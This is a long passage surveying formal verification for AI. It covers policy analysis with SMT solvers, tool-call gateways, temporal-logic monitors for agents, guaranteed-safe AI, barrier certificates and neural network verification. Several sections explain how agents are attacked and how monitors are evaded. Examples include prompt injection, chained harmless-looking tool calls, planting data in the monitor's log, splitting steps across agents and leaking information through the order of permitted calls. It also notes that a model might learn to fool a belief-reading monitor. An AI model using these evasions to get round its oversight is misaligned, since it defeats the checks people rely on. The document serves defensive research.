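| Agent's tool call | The refund is at most $100 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, at a gateway |
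| Answer about written rules | It follows from the refund policy | Only after translation | Yes | With effort | Yes, but it takes seconds | Yes, with a delay |
| Medical advice | It doesn't harm the patient | No | No, it depends on the patient | No | No | Yes, but there is no sound check to pass |
| Persuasive text | It doesn't mislead readers | No | No, it depends on the readers | No | No | Yes, but there is no sound check to pass |

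Checking a different property of the same output can change its whole row. A program can determine from the text of a database query which tables the query reads, but not whether it finds the orders the user had in mind. For a piece of medical advice, the property "the dose is below the listed maximum" meets all five conditions once software has correctly extracted the drug and the dose, though the advice may still be wrong for the patient.

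### Analysing an access policy

An access policy determines who may do what to which data. In Cedar, a policy language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), each request has a principal (the person or program asking), an action and a resource. Cedar allows a request if at least one `permit` rule matches and no `forbid` rule does.

Suppose a clinic asks a language model for a policy on patient records and requires that only administrators can delete a record. The model drafts two rules:

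```
permit (principal in Role::"Admin", action, resource);

permit (principal, action, resource)
when { principal == resource.author };
```

The rule for authors is supposed to let doctors read and correct the records they wrote. But it doesn't name an action, so Cedar applies it to every action.

To test the requirement, an analysis tool asks an SMT solver for a request that breaks it. If p is the principal, a the action and r the record, the query is

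not admin(p) and a = delete and (admin(p) or p = author(r))

The part in the last brackets is true when the policy allows the request. Its first half contradicts "not admin(p)", but its second half doesn't, so the solver returns an example: Dr Lee, who isn't an administrator, deletes record 7, which she wrote. The model then limits the authors' rule to reading and editing, and the query becomes

not admin(p) and a = delete and (admin(p) or (p = author(r) and (a = read or a = edit)))

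Both halves now contradict an earlier condition, so the solver reports "unsat" (unsatisfiable). This means that no request by a non-administrator can delete a record, however many users and records the clinic has. A tester, by contrast, could have logged in as Dr Lee, tried to delete a colleague's record and found nothing wrong with the first draft.

The proof covers every possible list of users, so it does not depend on who the administrators are. If someone adds Dr Lee to the list, she can delete records. A policy that refuses every request would also meet the requirement, so the clinic needs another query to check whether the policy refuses any administrator's deletion request.

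A solver can also compare two policies by searching for a request that one allows and the other doesn't, as *How We Built Cedar* (2024) describes. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* applies this to a photo-sharing site. The original rule let people view their own photos and any public image file. A developer split it into simpler rules, one of which forbade access to private files. Because `forbid` overrides `permit`, owners could no longer see their own private photos. The tool reported that the new policy allowed less than the old one, and it proved the two equivalent once the new policy was fixed.

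### What the analysis costs

Cedar's designers made this analysis practical by restricting the language. Every policy that passes Cedar's type checker translates into a decidable part of SMT. *Cedar* (2024) reports that encoding and solving a query took 75.1 milliseconds on average.

*SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) proves in Lean that the translation is correct in both directions. If the solver correctly answers "unsat", no request breaks the requirement, and if the tool reports a counterexample, that request is possible. The second guarantee takes extra work because solvers may return impossible solutions. In an example about an online school, the solver's solution made a category of courses a member of itself. SymCert keeps the part of the solution that the policies depend on and replaces the rest with safe defaults.

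Building SymCert took about 660 hours, more than 500 of them for proofs. After that, Torlak wrote and verified five kinds of analysis in one working day. On eight example applications, a typical query took less than 20 milliseconds to generate and less than 40 to solve. The tool found redundant or ineffective rules in three of the applications.

Users still have to trust the solver, which supplies no certificate here. They also have to trust AWS's service, which runs a Rust translation of the Lean program. The developers haven't verified the translation, but they compare it with the Lean version every day on random inputs.

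Policy analysis is one of the clearest examples of logical reasoning used at scale outside a neural network. Torlak reports that Zelkova, an older tool for AWS's main policy language, runs a billion times a day. It lacks SymCert's second guarantee, so it may warn about requests that can't occur. Most of these runs don't involve language models, but the same query works whether a person or a model wrote the policy.

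### Checking a single tool call

AI agents act through *tool calls*, requests to other software to, for example, send an email or issue a refund. Checking one call against a policy is much simpler than analysing the policy and needs no solver. If Dr Lee's agent asks to delete record 7, the principal, action and record are all known, so a program only has to evaluate the rules.

*Prove It, Part 2* (Buliani, Chunawala et al., 2026) describes an AWS service that places a gateway between agents and their tools and refuses any call that no Cedar rule permits. The rules for an appointment agent, for example, might limit patients to their own records, bookings to business hours and refunds to a fixed amount. The limits hold even if an attacker takes over the agent, provided the agent can reach the tools only through the gateway. The article promotes the service to start-ups and gives no measurements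 of how well the gateway works.

A gateway enforces its rules even when they are wrong, so with the clinic's first draft it would have let Dr Lee's agent delete the record. Analysis finds that mistake in advance but can't stop a call, so the clinic needs both analysis and the gateway. Before installing a policy, the AWS service automatically looks for rules that allow everything, refuse everything or have no effect. The clinic's draft would probably have passed these checks, because it broke a requirement that only the clinic knew.

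### Answers about written rules

A chatbot's answer about a refund policy is in ordinary prose, so a solver can check it only after something has translated both the policy and the answer into logic. AWS sells a service for this called Automated Reasoning checks. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, explains how it works, using a park's admission prices as an example.

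The park charges $50, or 75% of that in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee, and a 10% tax applies at the end. Visitors can also buy credits for 60 cents each, each worth a dollar towards admission, but then their discount is at most 25%. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough for a low-season visit, and the chatbot says no.

Before anyone asks a question, a language model turns the price list into rules such as "if it is the low season, the admission fee is 0.75 times the base fee". People can inspect, test and correct these rules. When the chatbot answers, language models translate the question and answer into premises (a senior, the low season, $35.40) and a conclusion (no entry). The solver then checks whether the conclusion follows from the premises and the rules.

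It doesn't follow. Without credits, the visit costs (37.50 × 0.6 + 10) × 1.1 = $35.75, which is 35 cents too much. With 15 credits, which cost $9, the fee before tax is 37.50 × 0.75 + 10 = $38.125. The credits cover $15 of that, and the senior pays the remaining $23.125 in cash. Together, the cash and the $9 for credits come to about $35.34 with tax. The solver returns both cases, which the chatbot can use to correct its answer. Two language models from 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, accepted the chatbot's answer as correct.

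### Three translations of the same answer

To catch mistranslations, the service has three language models translate each answer independently. A solver compares the translations by meaning, so "at least $50" and "not less than $50" count as the same. For each claim, the solver counts the translations that imply it, excluding any that do so only by making the claim's premises impossible. By default all three must agree. If they don't, the service reports that the answer is ambiguous and shows two translations that differ.

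An and colleagues tested this on 563 answers about published documents, each checked three times. Of the 1,689 decisions, 1,131 were on answers that followed from the documents and 558 were on answers that didn't. They compared the service with a language model acting as a judge.

| Method | Wrong answers approved (of 558) | Right answers approved (of 1,131) | Share of approvals that were right |
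|---|---|---|---|
| Solver, three translations that agree | 10 | 169 | 94.4% |
| Solver, one translation | 27 | 317 | 92.2% |
| Language-model judge, three votes that agree | 30 | 366 | 92.4% |

An and colleagues give the service's "soundness" as 99.4%, but they use the word unusually, counting the 10 wrong approvals as a share of all 1,689 decisions, including the many refusals. By that measure, a service that never approved anything would score 100%. They acknowledge that the measure rewards refusals, so they also report the share of right answers that the service approved, which was only 14.9%. In the paper, 94.4% of the answers marked as valid in this benchmark were valid, so about one approval in 18 was wrong. Buliani and colleagues give this figure as over 99%.

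Requiring three translations to agree removed 17 of the 27 wrong approvals but also 148 correct ones. The remaining ten may come from mistakes that all three translators made, or from errors in the formal version of the policy, which all three use.

The solver also compares less favourably with the judge than the percentages in AWS's publicity suggest. With one translation, it made nearly as many wrong approvals as the judge and approved fewer right answers. But nobody had corrected the automatically generated rules in this test. In a case study of an airline's refund policy, several hours of correcting the rules by hand raised the number of right answers approved from 11 to 20 out of 44 and cut wrong approvals from two to none. The case study was small, and the people correcting the rules had already seen about two thirds of its questions.

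The airline's policy also illustrates how hard it can be to put a written rule into checkable form. It offers refunds for delays of at least five hours without making clear whether passengers who travelled anyway can claim one. It also states a general rule that passengers who didn't take a flight that operated get no refund, then makes an exception for those the airline refused to let board. The automatic translation turned both the general rule and the exception into strict rules, which together implied that no one could be refused boarding on a flight that operated. The solver detected the contradiction, but a person had to decide what the airline meant.

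The solver-based service did have a clear advantage when a language model repeatedly rewrote rejected answers. The test included 14 questions that the documents don't answer. After up to ten rewrites, the service had approved an answer to one of these questions, a language-model judge with three votes had approved answers to nine, and three other language-model methods had approved answers to all 14. The sample is small, but the result fits the earlier evidence that learned verifiers become less reliable when a model's outputs are repeatedly adjusted to pass them.

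A check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average. The service also doesn't meet the fifth condition by itself, because it only reports its findings. The company that runs the chatbot has to write the software that blocks the answer.

### Reports that are only partly formal

Another way to check prose is to use exact checks only for the parts with a fixed format. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* describes a system that a German expert uses to write reports on damaged medical devices. It runs entirely on local computers because the expert must keep the cases confidential.

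Before the language model starts writing, a logical gate checks whether it has enough information. For a damage description, for example, the gate requires either the device's type, serial number and category, or its category, an account of the damage and the party involved. If neither set is complete, the model doesn't start. After the model has written a chapter, the system compares its dates, numbers and identifiers with the source material. The system accepts 03.11.2024 for 2024-11-03 but flags an identifier that ends in the letter O where the source has a zero. It assesses whole statements with several measures of similarity, most of which compare wording or meaning numerically.

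In 100 test runs per component, the gate found every missing requirement. The later checks detected 83% of invented dates, numbers and identifiers and 72% of invented statements, but only 65% of the statements that the model had wrongly left out. The gate took less than 20 milliseconds, while comparing statements took 16.6 seconds per chapter.

Only the gate provides a guarantee, which covers the information that goes into the report but not the output text. The expert still has to review every report. The system cut the total time per report by 30% across six reports by one expert, although the final review took twice as long as before.

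### When permitted actions add up to harm

A common objection to rules for tool calls is that a series of harmless-looking calls can do harm. An agent may need permission to read the clinic's patient list and to send email, but it shouldn't email the list to a stranger. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) cites STAC, a collection of 483 such attacks whose creators report success rates above 90%.

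A gateway that considers only the current call can't prevent this without forbidding one of the two actions altogether. A *monitor* with a memory can. It keeps a log of what the agent has done and refuses any call that would make the log break a rule. According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, researchers mostly write rules for agents in temporal logic, which adds ideas such as "always" and "earlier" to ordinary logic. A rule about deletions might be

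always, for every record x: delete(x) → earlier approve(x)

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) proves that, in one such system, if the log satisfies the rules and the system allows a call, the log still satisfies them after that call is added. An empty log satisfies a rule like the one above, so the agent can never break it by making calls. If the agent can't find a permitted call within a fixed number of attempts, the system reports an error.

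Such checks are practical because the log is finite, so a statement about "every earlier call" can be written as a list of ordinary conditions, one per call. *VIGIL* (2026) uses this to make each decision with a single SMT query.

### Writing the rules for each task

A fixed rule suits an agent with a fixed job, but a general assistant might have to send money for one user and never for another. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system from Google in which a language model writes a new policy for every task. The model receives only the user's request and the tool descriptions, so instructions an attacker has planted in an email or web page can't influence the policy.

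For the request "Pay my Acme invoice", the policy requires the agent to read the list of invoices before it pays, to pay only Acme, and to pay only an amount on the list. Sapien turns this policy into an automaton, a diagram of states in which each permitted call leads to the next. It also stores what the calls returned, such as the invoice amounts. A rule can include a question for a language model, such as whether an email is a faithful summary of a document. The answer can only restrict the agent further, so the fixed conditions, such as the recipient, still apply if an attacker fools that model.

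Tiffany and colleagues assume that an attacker fully controls the agent, and ask whether any sequence of calls the policy permits would achieve the attacker's goal. This is a stricter test than planting malicious instructions that the agent may or may not notice. They compare Sapien with a simple list of permitted tools for each task.

| Benchmark | Attacks ruled out by Sapien | Attacks ruled out by a list of tools |
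|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, 949 attacks on short tasks | 93.2% to 95.2%, depending on the model | 82.7% to 86.8% |
| Toolathlon, 212 attacks on long tasks | 64.6% | 32.4% |

The attacks on long tasks are harder to rule out because they use the same tools as the task. In one example, the user asks for a summary of job interviews, and the attacker wants the summary to strongly recommend a rejected candidate. The agent has to write the summary file in either case, and only the meaning of the text differs.

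Sapien made agents only slightly less useful. They completed one to five fewer of the 97 short tasks than without a policy. Some tasks failed because the model that wrote the policy couldn't see the data. For example, one policy required a hotel called "London Luxury Hotel", which the database listed as "London Luxury".

Nobody reviews these policies, so Sapien only partly meets the third condition. It enforces its rules exactly, but the rules depend on a language model's reading of the request. A vague request also leads to a loose policy. If the user asks the agent to do everything on an online to-do list, Sapien writes rules for those tasks once the agent has fetched the list, so an attacker who can edit the list can add a task that Sapien will permit.

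### What the log has to contain

Kekatos and colleagues tested five general rules, such as "no payment, deletion or export without earlier approval", on recorded runs of agents from AgentDojo. The rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks but also 29.3% of harmless runs. In the banking tasks, they flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of harmless runs, because ordinary banking consists largely of payments.

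A rule that requires earlier approval forbids every payment because the recorded runs contain no approvals, not because the logic is faulty. The programs that applied the rules were also reliable. On the STAC attacks, three independent monitors, one with a formally verified core, flagged exactly the same 347 cases. More precise rules need records of who approved what and when, which the benchmarks mostly lack.

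An attacker may also be able to write to the log. If a rule allows payments only to accounts that appeared earlier in the run, an attacker can satisfy it by planting an account number in a message the agent reads. In Kekatos and colleagues' tests, one planted line defeated a simple rule of this kind in 94% to 99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Requiring the information to come from the proper lookup stopped the attack and caused no additional false alarms.

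Attackers can also split a sequence of steps between agents. If one agent reads the patient list and passes it to another, which emails it, neither agent's log contains both steps. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes FORGE, a system that records which events depend on which others, even across agents. A rule can then forbid any email that depends on the patient list, however many steps lie between them.

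### Which sequences a monitor can prevent

The objection about sequences therefore applies to checks on single calls but not to checks on logs, which have their own limits. In 2000 Fred Schneider showed that a monitor that can only watch a program and stop it can enforce only *safety properties*. These are rules for which every violation happens at a definite step and can't be undone by anything later. To enforce such a rule, the monitor must also be able to refuse that step.

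| Requirement | Can a monitor enforce it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No email to outsiders after reading the patient list | Yes | It can refuse the email |
| All refunds in a day add up to at most $1,000 | Yes, if it sees every refund | It can keep a running total |
| The agent informs the patient within 24 hours | No, but it can detect a violation | Refusing calls doesn't make the agent act |
| The agent finishes the task eventually | No | It might always finish later |
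| The agent's choices don't reveal a secret | Not in general | One log doesn't show what the agent would have done with a different secret |
| The user isn't planning a fraud | No | Honest and dishonest users can produce the same log |

An attacker can exploit the third and fourth rows by persuading an agent to stop working. Tiffany and colleagues acknowledge that Sapien doesn't prevent this, because an agent that does nothing makes no forbidden call. They also acknowledge that an agent can leak information through the order or timing of permitted calls. If an agent may do ten pairs of tasks in either order within each pair, it can convey any of 1,024 (2¹⁰) messages through its choices. A stricter policy could fix the order within every pair, but it would reject many harmless ways of doing the work.

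Intent can't be checked for a more basic reason: people with different intentions can produce the same log. Suppose two employees ask an agent to send the same customer list to the same outside address. One thinks the address belongs to the company's accountant, and the other knows it belongs to a buyer of stolen data. The two logs are identical, so a monitor that uses only the log has to allow both or refuse both. If the company requires a manager's approval, the logs may differ, and the monitor can enforce "no export without approval". But that rule checks only for approval, and a dishonest employee may deceive the manager. Sapien also doesn't check the user's intent. If the user asks for a fraudulent email, Sapien's policy will permit the agent to write it.

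The consequences of an agent's actions are also hard to put into checkable form. An agent might buy ordinary laboratory supplies in ten orders, each harmless on its own. Whether the supplies are dangerous together depends on chemistry and on what the buyer does with them, and neither is in the log. A monitor can block a combination that experts have listed as dangerous, even if the orders are weeks apart, but it will allow one that nobody has listed.

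## Claims about the physical world and about the model itself

To check a claim about the consequences of an AI's outputs, a verifier needs both the outputs, or a log of them, and a formal description of how the world responds. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes to supply such a description.

"Guaranteed safe AI" is a family of approaches with three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* proves that the AI or its output meets the specification in that world model, or at least puts a limit on the probability of a violation. The AI can remain a black box that proposes plans and proofs, because no plan takes effect until it passes the verifier. This is artifact checking with the extra assumption that the world model is right.

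Dalrymple and colleagues give examples that require modelling very different amounts of the world. To check a program's translation from C into Rust, the verifier needs assumptions about the program's inputs and what attackers can do. To approve a plan for stabilising the climate, it needs a model of how the climate responds to every intervention in the plan.

### A certificate for a refrigerator

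Control engineers already prove claims of this kind about simple systems. Suppose a vaccine refrigerator has to stay between 2 and 8 °C. Let x be the difference between its temperature and the target of 5 °C. Once a minute the controller corrects half of this difference, while heat from outside and other disturbances change the temperature by w. The world model limits w to one degree in either direction:

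next x = x/2 + w, where −1 ≤ w ≤ 1

The refrigerator starts with x between −1 and 1. The unsafe set contains every x below −3 or above 3. No number of simulations can show that x never enters this set, because there are infinitely many sequences of disturbances. A *barrier certificate* can. It is a function that separates the states the system can reach from the unsafe ones. A candidate is

B(x) = x² − 4

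and it has to meet three conditions:

1. B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting x. Here x² is at most 1, so B(x) is at most −3.
2. B(x) > 0 for every unsafe x. Here x² is more than 9, so B(x) is more than 5.
3. If B(x) ≤ 0 and w is within its limits, then B(x/2 + w) ≤ 0. If B(x) ≤ 0, then x is between −2 and 2 and x/2 is between −1 and 1. Adding w gives a number between −2 and 2, so B is still at most 0.

B starts at or below zero and no step can make it positive, so the temperature stays in the safe range no matter how long the refrigerator runs. B works like a loop invariant in a program. A solver can check the third condition by looking for a counterexample, which would have to satisfy x ≤ 2, w ≤ 1 and x/2 + w > 2. The Farkas multipliers 1/2, 1 and 1 prove that there is none.

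For systems with many interacting variables, finding such a function can be very hard. In *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a British research programme, Ammann suggests training neural networks to serve as certificates. AI would search for the function, and a small trusted checker would test whether it meets the conditions.

If someone leaves the refrigerator door open, adding 2 degrees every minute, x rises from 0 to 2, then 3, then 3.5, so after three minutes the vaccines are at 8.5 °C. The proof is still valid, but it applies only to disturbances of at most one degree. A smaller excess may do no harm. If w is always 1.2, x approaches 2.4 and stays in the safe range, although B no longer proves this.

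### "The only path"

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, make the stronger claim that provable safety is the only path to controllable AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks). They want hardware to require proofs too, so that a graphics processor would not run a program without a proof of compliance and a DNA synthesiser would not operate without a proof of safety. They argue that no AI, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. But a proof about the physical world shows only that something is impossible in a model of it, as with the temperature of 8.5 °C.

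Tegmark and Omohundro's argument for "only" uses Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that holds in every situation the axioms allow has a proof from those axioms. Computers have a finite number of states, so they conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful adversary may find. This is correct in principle for a finite machine with a complete description, but the shortest proof may be impossibly long, so failing to find one doesn't show that the machine has a flaw. A proof about the physical world may also be missing because the axioms allow situations that never occur.

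### The critics' case

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that nobody has obtained a guarantee as strong as a proof for any engineered system in the physical world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to rule out certain failures in the landing software, but this didn't guarantee against a defective transistor or a failed landing. According to one analysis he cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of that risk.

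The threats that worry AI safety researchers are harder to model than a landing. Dickson argues that to prove a new DNA sequence is harmless, a verifier would have to simulate years of its effects on a human body. In 2022 a leading simulation of one very simple cell covered 20 minutes of simulated time, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a body would also require initial measurements, and Google scientists collected 1.4 petabytes of data when they mapped about a millionth of a human brain. Dickson accepts that AI will help with proofs, but he sees little sign that it will soon provide such models and measurements.

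He also asks how the owner of a DNA synthesiser could know that it is the machine the proof describes, with no hidden changes or manufacturing defects. Checking is even harder for users of an online chatbot, because they can't inspect the computer that runs it. Ammann lists this among the problems her programme still has to solve.

One commenter on Dickson's essay objects that he addresses a harder problem than Dalrymple and colleagues pose, since they mention synthesisers that cannot make *certain* pathogens. Software can compare a sequence with a list of known pathogens without simulating a person. But another example from Dalrymple and colleagues requires proof that a sequence's risk of harmful applications stays below a set limit, which does require the biology Dickson describes. A speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a recorded talk, likens such demands to asking for a thousand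 years of progress in microbiology. The speaker supports using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for work on AI safety.

Software poses a similar difficulty. A commenter on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* imagines a program that sends a series of ordinary requests and triggers an unknown bug in someone else's database server. Proving that this can never happen would require a description of every server the program might contact, including its bugs.

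### What the proponents reply

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model should include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is provably safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

Suppose the chance that a disturbance exceeds one degree is at most one in a million in any minute, whatever happened before. The refrigerator then stays safe for a day with probability at least 99.86%, and for a year with probability at least 59%. The real figure may be much higher, because a single large disturbance often does no harm. But the one-in-a-million bound, ε, has to come from measurements, which are a poor guide to what an adversary will do, such as propping the door open to spoil the vaccines.

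Designers can also make the model more conservative. If it allows disturbances of 2 degrees, the original controller fails, but one that corrects three quarters of the difference each minute passes with B(x) = x² − 9, because 3/4 + 2 is less than 3. If the model allows disturbances of more than 3 degrees, no controller that acts once a minute can pass. For human behaviour, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying a set of things people might do and requiring safety for all of them. This could work for a robot that moves slowly around pedestrians, because people can only move so fast. It would not work for a chatbot, because every text has some possible reader who could misunderstand it, so the verifier would have to reject everything.

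Another reply is to start with narrow tasks, such as building a machine that nobody can log into without the right credentials or a chip that stops working outside a permitted region. Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend comparing the model with observations while the system runs, and handing control to a simpler backup if the two disagree. The refrigerator's software could detect the open door after one minute, when x jumps from 0 to 2, leaving the backup two minutes to act.

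Their most general reply is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes those assumptions explicit. This is an advantage because an outside reviewer can challenge the one-degree limit, but stating the limit doesn't make it correct.

In the same discussion, Omohundro replied to Dickson that designers don't have to verify arbitrary systems because they can build systems that are easy to verify. He also believes that physicists already have a complete theory of everyday phenomena. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's worry that a proof could become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories, but if Omohundro is right, such revisions shouldn't affect everyday machines. A commenter objected on more practical grounds that nobody can work out from fundamental physics how water freezes under pressure without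 relying on experiments along the way.

Omohundro added that he focuses on protecting infrastructure from attacks by AI. This is a more modest aim than proving that an AI is safe, and formal methods are better suited to it. A commenter pointed out that a hostile AI could build its own equipment outside the protected infrastructure, and Omohundro agreed that this problem could be huge.

### Safeguarded AI changes course

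ARIA, a British government research agency, has put £59 million into a programme that Dalrymple launched based on these ideas. According to Ammann, the original plan in early 2024 was to show that powerful AI could work in safety-critical industries behind a "gatekeeper" that lets through only verified outputs. Success was supposed to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only this way.

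The programme has since changed direction twice. In late 2025, shortly before applications closed, it cancelled the selection of a team to develop specialised AI. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he had come to expect general AI models to acquire most of the necessary abilities without that work. Its £18 million went towards tools for modelling and proof instead. The agency then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's main page, attributes this change to rapid progress that had disproved the assumption that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Ammann, who has replaced Dalrymple as director, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

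The programme runs until the end of 2027 and now funds eight cybersecurity projects, whose targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. ARIA opened a further call for proposals in September 2026. HACMS, an earlier American military programme, is a good precedent for this work. Its verified components, such as seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a crewed helicopter.

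ARIA gives other reasons for the change and is letting its first projects on physical systems finish, so the change doesn't prove Dickson right. But most of the programme's results will now come from software, where a world model is easiest to write, so they will do little to show whether such guarantees can work for medicine or the climate.

### Proving that small changes don't matter

The refrigerator's controller is a single line of arithmetic. If a neural network computed the correction instead, the third condition on B would become a claim about that network. A trained network is a file of fixed numbers, so a program can examine it.

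Tegmark and Omohundro consider language models too messy to verify and would rather extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes what he calls a toy example, in which a network had learned to add numbers. His team's software turned the network into a Python program, and the team proved in Dafny that the program adds any numbers correctly.

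Researchers in neural network verification usually keep the network as it is and prove something limited about it. A common property is *local robustness*, which for an image x₀ and a small number ε requires

for every x whose pixels each differ from those of x₀ by at most ε: the network gives x the same label as x₀

This is another "never" claim, and nobody can try every image in the range.

A very small network shows how verifiers approach the problem. It takes a number x between −1 and 1 and computes

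a = max(0, x), b = max(0, −x), score = 1.5 − a − b

The claim is that the score is always positive. The verifier first bounds each neuron separately. Both a and b are between 0 and 1, so the score is at least −0.5, which doesn't prove the claim. The two neurons can't both be 1, but the separate bounds don't account for that. The verifier therefore splits the problem into two cases. If x is at least 0, then b is 0, and if x is at most 0, then a is 0. The score is at least 0.5 in both cases, so the claim holds. With k undecided neurons, there may be up to 2ᵏ cases.

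The best tools are designed to avoid most of these cases. α,β-CROWN tracks linear relationships between neurons instead of separate limits for each one, and splits a case only when its bounds are too loose. It came first among eleven teams in the field's annual competition, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The previous competition had eight teams, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

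The competition's benchmarks include ACAS Xu, a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 hidden neurons each, and VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. The largest language models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more. Even for the benchmark networks, a tool may not be able to decide every claim. A robustness claim covers only small changes to one image, so a proof for one photograph of a stop sign doesn't extend to another photograph.

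### Network verifiers that produce proofs

A tool in the competition earns 10 points for a right answer and loses 150 for a wrong one. It must support a reported violation with the input that causes it, but it needs no certificate to report that a property holds. The organisers accept that answer unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. SAT solvers were in a similar position before their competition began to require certificates.

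Network verifiers can produce certificates too. In 2022 Omri Isac and colleagues extended the verifier Marabou to write proofs as trees, and tested it on ACAS Xu. Each branching point splits a neuron into its two cases, and each final case comes with Farkas multipliers. For the small network above, the tree has two final cases. In the first, x is at least 0, and a score of 0 or less would require x to be at least 1.5, which contradicts x ≤ 1. The checker only has to confirm that no case is missing and that each contradiction is real. But it has to check every case, and the certificate grows with the number of splits.

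Even a correct proof may not apply exactly to the network that runs. Ladner and colleagues point out that many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, while processors round numbers. The competition used to accept counterexamples that slightly violated the property's conditions, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and both could be counted correct. Since 2026 a counterexample must meet the input conditions exactly. If it misses the output conditions by no more than 0.0001, the tool keeps its points, but its answer can't be used to mark a rival's wrong.

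### Compact proofs

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proves a minimum accuracy over all possible inputs, whereas robustness proofs cover the neighbourhood of one input. The proofs use *mechanistic interpretability*, working out from a network's weights what algorithm it has learned.

They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each has one layer and 8,320 parameters, calculated from the dimensions they give. All of them learned roughly the same method. The attention a network gives a number grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, and the network then copies the number that gets the most attention.

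A proof has two parts. One is a program C that computes a number from the weights. The other is a theorem, which people prove once, that for every network M of this design

C(M) ≤ accuracy of M

The simplest C runs the network on all 64⁴, or about 17 million, inputs. Shorter proofs use the explanation to avoid running every input. For example, one considers only sequences with at most three different numbers and assumes the worst order. A proof has to assume the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out.

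| Method | Operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷, about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Analyse the network's main parts separately | 2²⁵, about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the explanation of how those parts work | 2²¹, about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same with a cruder limit on errors | 2²¹, about 2 million | 34.9% |

The second method cuts the work by a factor of about four million and still proves a useful accuracy. The shorter proofs guarantee much less accuracy, although the networks are just as accurate. Gross and colleagues attribute this to small remainders in the weights that seem to have no structure. In practice the errors from these remainders partly cancel, but a proof has to allow for all of them adding up. If each layer could enlarge the worst-case error by 10%, 50 layers would enlarge it more than a hundredfold. Gross and colleagues call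 this a key challenge for the method.

For now, compact proofs may be more useful for testing explanations of how a network works. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends this use because a better explanation gives a tighter limit with less computation.

### "This model is honest"

Tegmark and Omohundro write that people who want to be sure an AGI never lies should run only versions that provably don't. A first attempt at the specification might be

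for every prompt p and statement s: if the model asserts s in reply to p, the model believes s

Dalrymple and colleagues explain that verifying a claim about a model's beliefs requires a reliable way to extract those beliefs, which is difficult when the model is a black box. People also disagree about borderline cases of lying. A developer could train a second network to read the model's beliefs from its internal activity, and use that network's verdict in place of "believes" in the specification. The theorem would then be about the second network's verdicts. This specification would be weak because the model might learn to fool that network.

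The condition "s is true" cannot replace "the model believes s" either. The resulting rule would count honest mistakes as violations and would allow a model to mislead people with carefully chosen facts. The verifier would also need a world model that covers everything anyone might ask about.

Even if everyone accepted a definition, someone would still have to prove that the model meets it. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. Gross and colleagues used inputs of only four numbers because running the model on every possible input would not have been feasible with longer sequences. Nobody has an explanation of a large language model that would shorten such a proof enough. The claim therefore fails at least two of the five conditions for a sound check, because people cannot state it formally and checking it would take too much computation.

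Some individual statements are much easier to check. If a coding agent reports that all its tests passed, a program can compare the report with the test log without any information about what the model believes.
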